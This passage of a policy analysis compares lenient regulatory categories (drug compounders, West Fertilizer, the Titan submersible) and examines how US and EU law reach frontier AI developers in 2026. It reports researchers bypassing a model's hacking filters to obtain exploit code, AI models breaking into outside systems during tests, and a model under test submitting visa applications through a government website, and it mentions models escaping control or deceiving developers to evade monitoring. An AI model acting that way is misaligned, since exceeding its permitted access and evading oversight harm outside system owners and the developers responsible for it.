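By 2016 the FDA had inspected 59 of the 91 facilities that had registered, according to *GAO Report Highlights Ongoing Challenges in Oversight of Drug Compounders* (Mezher, 2016). Many of the others withdrew their registration before the agency scheduled a visit, and some were not yet operating when inspectors tried to visit. Of the 59 outsourcing facilities in April 2016, 40 had failed to file some or all of the required reports on what they were making. An FDA official told GAO that the agency had acted on missing reports only when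 it was already pursuing another violation.

The numbers of facilities and inspections have since grown. The following figures come from the FY 2024 and FY 2025 editions of FDA's *Annual Report to Congress Compounding Quality Act*.

| Fiscal year | Registered during the year | Withdrew | Registered at year end | Inspections | Of which repeat visits to check on faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76 | 4 | 72 | 18 | 5 |
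| 2024 | 90 | 7 | 83 | 33 | 13 |
| 2025 | 97 | 4 | 93 | 42 | 17 |

Another 12 companies applied in 2025 but never paid the fee. The annual reports do not include whether the companies that withdrew had already been inspected, so nobody can tell from these figures whether firms still leave to avoid an inspection. A company may also withdraw simply because it has stopped production or gone back to filling individual prescriptions.

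More worryingly, as of 10 August 2026 the FDA had not yet inspected 40 of the 98 facilities on its public list, *Registered Outsourcing Facilities*. Nineteen of those 40 had first registered before 2025, and one had been on the list since April 2022. The FDA explains that it waits to inspect a facility until it has confirmed that the facility is making and distributing drugs, so some of the 40 may have produced nothing. But a facility can ship drugs before it is inspected. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, points out in *What is a 503B outsourcing facility* that the FDA has fallen short of its goal of inspecting new facilities within two months.

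The FDA listed objectionable conditions in writing after its most recent visit to 55 of the 58 facilities it had inspected. The equivalent share in 2016 was 85%, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Compounding issues* (2016). Such a list is not a final finding that a company broke the law, and inspectors have a lot to examine at a facility that makes thousands of sterile products. Even so, an uninspected facility probably has faults that nobody has told it to fix.

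The opt-in design also does little about companies that never register. FDA's *Compounding Oversight and Compliance Actions* reports that investigators have identified many unregistered compounders that produce drugs on a large scale without individual prescriptions, as a conventional manufacturer would. These companies are breaking the law, not falling into a classification gap, but the FDA has to find them before it can act. An industry group estimated in 2013 that about 3,000 specialised pharmacies made sterile drugs. Most of them presumably filled individual prescriptions and had no need to register, so the few that did need to are hard to pick out.

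NECC would probably have stayed out of the new voluntary category too. Its managers faked prescriptions to look like an ordinary pharmacy, and the category would have given them no reason to stop. The less noticed half of the 2013 law was more useful against a company like that, because an FDA lawyer no longer has to work out which circuit's version of section 503A applies. The new category did more for hospitals, which can now buy from a supplier that has accepted federal standards and look up its inspection record.

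### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm-supply store in West, Texas, and detonated its stock of ammonium nitrate fertilizer. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). It also damaged a nursing home, an apartment complex and three schools. The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules or impose fines.

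The store kept two dangerous chemicals, anhydrous ammonia and ammonium nitrate. Anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that dealers store as a liquid under pressure, was on the Environmental Protection Agency's list for accident prevention, so the store had to file a plan describing what could go wrong and how it would respond. Its plan dealt with a leak of ammonia gas. Ammonium nitrate was not on that list or on the similar list kept by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator.

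The omission goes back to 1984, when toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. To prevent similar disasters, Congress told both agencies in 1990 to write rules against catastrophic chemical releases. The EPA chose chemicals mainly because they were toxic and could spread through the air, or because they were highly flammable. Ammonium nitrate fertilizer is a solid that does not drift or burn by itself, but it supplies oxygen to a fire and can explode if it becomes hot and contaminated. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board urged both agencies to cover more chemicals that are dangerous because of how they react, but neither changed its list.

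OSHA's rule did cover large quantities of ammonia, but it exempted retail facilities, which widened the gap. OSHA counted a store as retail if it made more than half its income from sales to end users, so a fertilizer dealer that sold mostly to farmers was exempt.

OSHA nevertheless had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, in a standard on explosives and blasting agents that dates from the 1970s, and it cited the store under that rule after the explosion. Few fertilizer dealers would look for their duties in a rule about explosives. The rule was also weak, since it allowed wooden storage bins like the store's. Before the explosion, OSHA had last inspected the store in 1985, when it imposed a $30 fine over the storage of ammonia.

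#### Recommendations and objections

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list and that OSHA either do the same or strengthen the explosives standard. The EPA rewrote its accident-prevention rule in 2017 and 2024 but left ammonium nitrate off the list both times. OSHA had not added it to its own list by 2024 either, though it started a programme of fertilizer inspections in Texas and several nearby states in 2018. A 2015 Texas law requires dealers to keep ammonium nitrate away from combustible material and lets fire marshals inspect their stores.

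The fertilizer industry argued that OSHA's existing standard was enough if dealers followed it. It said rules designed for chemical plants would cost small farm suppliers too much and push some of them to stop selling the product. Two trade associations set up a voluntary inspection scheme called ResponsibleAg. When OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption with a memorandum in 2015, the same associations sued. A federal appeals court struck the memorandum down the next year because OSHA had skipped the formal process for making a new rule.

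Industry groups gained another argument in May 2016, when federal investigators announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. A storage rule would not have stopped an arsonist, but it could still have changed what happened after the fire started, because a fire in a concrete building with metal bins is much less likely to reach and contaminate the fertilizer.

Listing the chemical would also have required the store to plan with the local fire department for an ammonium nitrate fire. Such planning might have saved more lives than any change to the building. Twelve of the 15 dead were responders, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board names the lack of planning for an incident at the site and poor training on hazardous materials among the factors in their deaths. A crew that knew the fertilizer could explode would have had good reason to withdraw and evacuate the neighbourhood.

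Ammonia was on the list, but the store did not fully comply with the rules for it. In 2006 the EPA fined the store $2,300, partly for failing to keep its ammonia plan up to date. A plan for the chemical that exploded might have been no better. The town had also grown up around the store without zoning rules to keep homes and schools at a distance, and adding the chemical to either federal list would not have changed that. The category mattered more here than at NECC, since the main federal programmes for preventing chemical disasters did not cover the chemical that exploded. But to prevent the deaths, the EPA or OSHA would have had to inspect the store as well as list the chemical.

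### The Titan submersible

In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that built and operated Titan. The U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of a two-year inquiry in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own findings in October 2025.

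Under US law, a submersible that carries even one paying passenger is a passenger vessel. The Coast Guard must review its design, inspect it and issue a certificate before it carries anyone. Research vessels get more lenient treatment, because the law does not count the scientists on board as passengers. OceanGate charged up to $250,000 for a place on a dive in its submersible, Titan. It called the customers "mission specialists", gave them small jobs and presented the expeditions as research. It did not register Titan in any country or get it approved by a classification society, a private body that checks ship designs. The dives took place in international waters from a Canadian ship.

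The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that OceanGate's design, testing, maintenance and inspection of Titan were inadequate and that the deaths were preventable. They found that the company had avoided scrutiny by exploiting its good reputation, the allowances for scientific work and confusion about the rules. The NTSB, which concentrated on the engineering, found that OceanGate had never established how strong the carbon-fibre hull was or how long it would last. A dive in 2022 damaged the hull, but the company misread its sensor data and kept using the hull.

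The stricter category would very likely have prevented the deaths on Titan. To certify the submersible, the Coast Guard would have needed evidence that its hull could repeatedly withstand the pressure almost four kilometres down, and according to the NTSB's findings, OceanGate had no such evidence. Since the company could not lawfully have sailed without a certificate, it would have had to build a different hull or cancel the dives. At NECC and West, by contrast, a stricter label would have helped only if an inspector had later visited and insisted on changes.

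But Titan probably never belonged in the lenient category. Its customers paid for a trip and went on it, as passengers do, whatever their job title. OceanGate classified itself, and no official tested the claim in time, though there was an opportunity in 2018. That year OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he raised concerns about the hull. He complained to OSHA, which handles whistleblower cases for seamen, and OSHA passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. Neither agency stopped the project, and Lochridge dropped his complaint later that year.

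The answer is less certain because, if the Coast Guard had insisted on a certificate, OceanGate might have registered Titan in a country with weaker rules and continued to dive from a foreign ship in international waters. The Coast Guard's investigators therefore recommended that the United States restrict the use of research status for submersibles, extend federal requirements to all American submersibles on commercial or scientific dives, and work for clearer international rules on passenger submersibles. The NTSB also found the existing rules insufficient and recommended new ones based on a study by an expert panel.

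### The bias in learning from disasters

All three cases were chosen because people died, so they are a poor guide to how often a lenient category leads to harm. Many stores sold ammonium nitrate under the same weak rules as West Fertilizer and never had a serious fire. An estimate of the gap's danger would need to include those stores too, but investigators normally visit only stores where there has been an explosion.

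Disasters also happen in strictly regulated categories. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Certification might seem useless to someone who studied only those crashes and sufficient to someone who studied only Titan.

The people who explain a disaster often have a stake in the explanation. An agency that failed to act has a reason to blame its statute, as the FDA did, and a trade group has a reason to say the existing rules were good enough.

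The evidence on compounding is better than most because some of it predates the outbreak. The FDA tested samples of compounded drugs in 2001 and 2006, and about a third failed at least one quality test each time. The Senate HELP Committee reports that the agency also linked at least 25 deaths between 2001 and 2011 to large-scale compounders. NECC was therefore an extreme example of a wider problem. Inspections after the outbreak found objectionable conditions at 30 of 31 pharmacies, but this is weaker evidence because the FDA had picked those pharmacies for warning signs such as earlier complaints and deaths.

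A fairer test would compare similar companies on either side of a regulatory boundary, before any of them has a disaster. That is not yet possible even in drug compounding, because the FDA inspects outsourcing facilities on a schedule but visits ordinary compounders mostly after complaints. As a result, the companies with the least oversight also have the fewest records.

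## Whether existing US law already reaches AI developers

The claim that AI developers escape oversight depends most on its second premise, that existing law has no category for their riskiest activities and no general power covers them. US federal law does lack such a category, but its general powers reach further than the premise implies. In June 2026, federal officials used one of these powers to make a company take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours.

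### Sector regulators and the use of a model

A sector regulator's authority usually begins when someone uses a model for a particular purpose. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall cars with defective driving software. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that uses a model to reject loan applications must still tell applicants why they were rejected. These duties fall on the firm that sells the car or makes the loan, and the company that trained the underlying model may learn of them only through its contract with that firm.

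Medical advice is a harder case, because people often ask general chatbots for it. Suppose a woman having a heart attack tells a chatbot that her jaw aches and she feels sick, and it replies that she probably has indigestion. The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device, but only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Officials infer that intention largely from how the maker labels and advertises the product. If the developer sells the chatbot as an assistant for writing, coding and general questions, and warns users not to rely on it for medical decisions, the FDA would struggle to treat it as a device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

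Suppose a start-up builds an app on the same model and advertises it as a way to check for heart attacks. The app is very probably a medical device, and the start-up has to satisfy the FDA's rules, even though the woman might get the same answer from it. The FDA would want evidence that the app recognises cardiac symptoms. It would have no reason to ask whether the underlying model can also write malicious software, or how well the model's developer protects the weights.

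Other health rules do not cover a general chatbot either. State medical boards license people, not software. Federal health privacy law binds clinics, insurers and their contractors, so it generally does not cover what the woman typed. California's ban on falsely implying a healthcare licence would apply only if the product's wording suggested she was talking to a clinician.

She could still sue the developer, and her state's attorney general could use consumer protection law. In October 2026, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The allegations include dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). So the developer may be held legally responsible for the advice, but no health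 regulator examined the chatbot before it went on sale.

### What the general powers can do

In their 2024 survey, Bullock and colleagues looked for powers that could help the government track and license frontier models without a new statute. They deliberately included some far-fetched ones and ranked them all by likely usefulness. The five below ranked highest.

| Power | Forecast in 2024 | What officials had done by December 2026 |
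|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to see further use | President Trump rescinded the order that had used it to demand reports from developers |
| Export controls | New uses likely soon | Commerce required a licence for foreign access to two models, then lifted the requirement |
| Emergency economic powers | Already the basis for a proposed rule on cloud companies | Commerce chose export controls instead when it wanted to restrict a model |
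| Funding and contract conditions | Reasonably likely in some form | The president told federal agencies to stop using one developer's products |
| FTC consumer protection | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing | The FTC subpoenaed two developers and demanded testimony from executives |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets officials collect information by regulation or subpoena. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act and told the Commerce Department to make developers report on the training of their largest models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries, but these reports were to continue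 indefinitely. Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that objection legally dubious, though they considered the use unusual for peacetime and saw some risk of executive overreach. Trump withdrew the order at the start of his second term.

The same act also lets officials allocate materials and facilities, so in theory they could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, no administration had used this power since the end of the Cold War, not even for masks and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and its 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

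The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency that arises largely abroad. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under the act that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks. The act would not cover an American developer selling to an American customer. Congress has also excluded "informational materials" from the act, and it is unclear whether that phrase includes a model's weights or its answers.

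The government can also influence developers as a customer. The president may attach conditions to federal contracts if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing, a test that courts apply leniently. An agency could, for example, refuse to buy from developers that release models without an outside safety review. A developer could avoid the condition by giving up federal business, so Bullock and colleagues suggested forbidding federal contractors to deal with developers that refused the condition. They called the idea novel and aggressive, but thought it would probably survive in court.

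In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that an appeals court declined to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed one company's possible financial loss against interference with military purchasing during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was less deferential about the evidence, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim".

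Anthropic claimed that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, so the government's purchasing power does reach an AI developer. But the measures cut off business without requiring a safety test or a report. Officials can use a general power for any purpose its wording allows, and reducing the risks from AI is only one.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic showed a limited audience its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House began talks with the industry about examining such models before release. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, delayed it because of fears about American competitiveness, and signed a revised version on 2 June.

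The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs security agencies to build classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Because the category depends on what a model can do, it avoids some of the problems of a threshold based on computing power. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check what the threshold is or which models meet it.

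Trump's executive order asks developers for access to their frontier AI models, but participation is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares it with Biden's order, which required developers to notify the government and share test results but did not ask for the models themselves.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits only what officials may create under section 3. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce could restrict a model ten days later without breaching the order.

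Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but chose not to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

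*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the framework also exempted open-weight models, though officials told companies they were considering extending it to them. Because of the exemption, the framework does not cover the models that a developer cannot withdraw after release. The administration has a reason to treat them leniently, since it wants American open models to become the world's preferred choice.

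### The June export controls

Export controls normally require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export". The rules generally do not cover material that anyone may freely copy, so they are poorly suited to regulating open-weight models. Extending the rules to publication could raise free-speech objections, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software.

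The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that restricted its sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

#### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters to block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

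Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones already on sale, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Commerce gave no public reasons when it acted.

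#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

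The main difficulty is that customers never receive the model. A user types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the user gets back only the answer. Commerce said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

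Commerce could answer that access to a model lets rivals copy it. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation does not turn a chatbot's replies into an export of the model. It compares this to the rule on deemed exports, which excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay considers IEEPA an even weaker basis.

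The order's breadth is a separate problem. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Commerce applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality, including a Canadian office worker using Fable 5 to draft a contract. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought it at least plausible that Commerce had the authority. He pointed out that model weights fit the definition of controlled technology well, although a control on weights would affect only people who handle them, mostly Anthropic's staff. He also suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as technology. But he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the case for Commerce's authority looks weaker now because the letter targeted the models themselves, not any class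 of answers.

No court has settled the matter. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, then dropped the case after access returned. Commerce can therefore make the same argument against another developer, which would have to decide whether to comply or fight while its product was off the market.

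#### How access resumed

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, which the company described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests.

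A licensing authority might attach conditions like these to a permit. In this case they came from private negotiations with one company, and no rule requires its competitors to match them.

### Whether the result is a licensing system

The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the export controls and the secret framework together amount to de facto licensing. Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration gave its approval in July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly wrote that his office had worked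 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The complaint is bipartisan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also spoke of a de facto licensing regime and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

The government denies that it is regulating. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that officials had tried to keep the order from being regulatory, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He argued that formal rules would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. On this view, the framework is a way to share information, and the export controls were a response to a specific danger.

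Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, made that position harder to defend at a House hearing in July. When a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary path, S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies will not see the path as fully voluntary when the official who can restrict their products tells them this.

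Even so, the arrangement was less orderly than licensing. Officials gained a similar power to delay releases, but without the procedures that make licensing decisions predictable and open to challenge. A drug company knows that it must apply to the FDA and what evidence to send, and it can challenge a refusal. Kessler told the hearing that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had to ask who in the administration would decide whether access could resume.

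Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the arrangement improved safety. Officials may have prevented a serious attack, or they may have kept useful defensive tools from hospitals and banks for more than two weeks over a minor flaw. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

In September the administration turned to promises from companies. Six companies signed a one-page accord agreeing to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the outside auditors by the end of the year,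 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can act against an AI company that breaks its public promises. Under the FTC Act, a claim or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. If a developer advertised its models as independently audited but had never hired an auditor, the agency would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

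The act also bans unfair practices. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. The agency used this ban to build much of American data security policy, suing companies one at a time for careless handling of personal data. Most settled and agreed to adopt better practices and accept outside audits. Several settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data.

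A similar settlement with a frontier developer could be detailed and last for years, but it would bind only that company. The agency's powers are also weaker than its reputation suggests, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It often has to wait until the company breaks a settlement or an order.

A separate provision, section 6(b), lets the FTC demand confidential information for a study without alleging any wrongdoing. Under Lina Khan, the FTC sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors and partners to examine their commercial ties. It used this power again in September 2025 to ask several companies how they protect children who use chatbots, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

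In April 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency should not become a general regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Six months later he was investigating the industry's safety practices. The statute had not changed in between, but developers had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into outside systems during tests.

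On 14 October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic, which was seeking investors for a share sale at the time, warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

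The marketing documents may be the most useful to the FTC. The hacking incidents do not fit consumer protection law well, because the immediate victims were the owners of the hacked systems, not chatbot customers. The FTC could argue that the break-ins exposed ordinary people's data, or that a developer misled its customers about how well it controlled its models. It would have more trouble with a model that helped someone build a weapon, a danger it has not traditionally handled.

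The FTC also doesn't have to use its authority for safety. It has proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Work on that question would leave its few AI specialists less time for containment failures.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Older laws can also reach a developer through its buildings. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines to generate electricity while it waited for a bigger grid connection. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source of such pollution generally needs a permit, and a large source needs one before construction begins.

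The dispute was about whether the turbines were stationary. Federal rules treat "nonroad engines" separately, and a portable engine can qualify if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, initially took the view that turbines on site for less than a year did not need one. In a June 2025 notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, the Southern Environmental Law Center alleged that xAI had installed as many as 35 turbines without permits. It argued that a turbine already subject to federal emission standards for stationary turbines cannot be a nonroad engine, no matter how briefly it stays on site.

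In July 2025 the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the EPA revised its standards for stationary turbines and made clear that they cover portable units too, which undercut the exemption.

In both the xAI and New England Compounding Center cases, a company operated for a long time in a lenient regulatory category while a regulator doubted its own authority. xAI ran turbines for about a year before it got the permit. Nearby residents breathed the emissions in the meantime, and the permit could not undo that exposure.

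Environmental law eventually brought the site under supervision, limiting its emissions and requiring it to keep records. An air inspector can find out how much fuel a turbine burned but has no authority to ask what the chips were computing. The permit is therefore evidence that xAI's power plant is regulated, but not that its models are.

### The difference between reach and regular oversight

How officials learned about the problems of 2026 is the best guide to whether anyone regularly watches AI developers. Commerce acted on Fable 5 after it learned of research at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The FTC opened its inquiry after companies disclosed their incidents.

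In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems, so the harm was slight. But the company reported the first application about five months after it was submitted. The White House then declared that AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

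Officials who depend on such reports lack the baseline of normal operations that Kwon and Casper consider necessary. They may never hear of a problem that the company does not notice or chooses not to mention.

Biden's reporting order came closest to routine federal observation of model training. It applied to every developer above a threshold and did not depend on an incident, but a new president could revoke it without Congress. Section 6(b) could support something similar today because it lets the FTC require annual as well as special reports. The FTC's failure to ask frontier developers for annual safety reports is an enforcement gap. There is also a classification gap, because no federal agency has the power to station inspectors at a developer or to make every developer obtain approval under published standards. State frontier laws fill some of the classification gap, and the bills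 pending in Congress would fill more.

The second premise is therefore too broad. US officials can restrict an AI company's models, question its executives and cut off its government business. But they usually have to learn of a danger from someone else and then decide to act.

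## Frontier categories defined by computing power and revenue

The EU's AI Act and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois each define a category for the most capable AI models. US federal law has no such category. The third premise of the argument that developers escape oversight is that these categories miss much of what matters. All four definitions start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

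### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act's broader tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because that range is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather stays outside the tier, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

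The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless it is in the stricter tier.

The stricter tier, for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the criteria for designation include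 the model's size, test performance and number of users.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this without relying on safeguards it has added. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

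Developers in this tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout each model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

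### The three state laws

California's SB 53 also has two tiers, but the company's revenue separates them. The statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

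New York's RAISE Act now uses both of California's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two thresholds.

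| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publishes a basic report with each new frontier model, reports critical safety incidents within 15 days and makes no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Publishes and follows a safety framework, publishes summaries of its risk assessments and sends the state summaries of risks from internal use |
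| New York | As in California, but reports incidents within 72 hours | As in California, and files a disclosure statement every two years and pays a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois | As in New York | As in California, and files a disclosure statement, pays a fee and hires an independent auditor every year from 2028 |

The basic report covers the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions, little of which concerns safety. Only large developers must also report the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risks are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone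 make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring.

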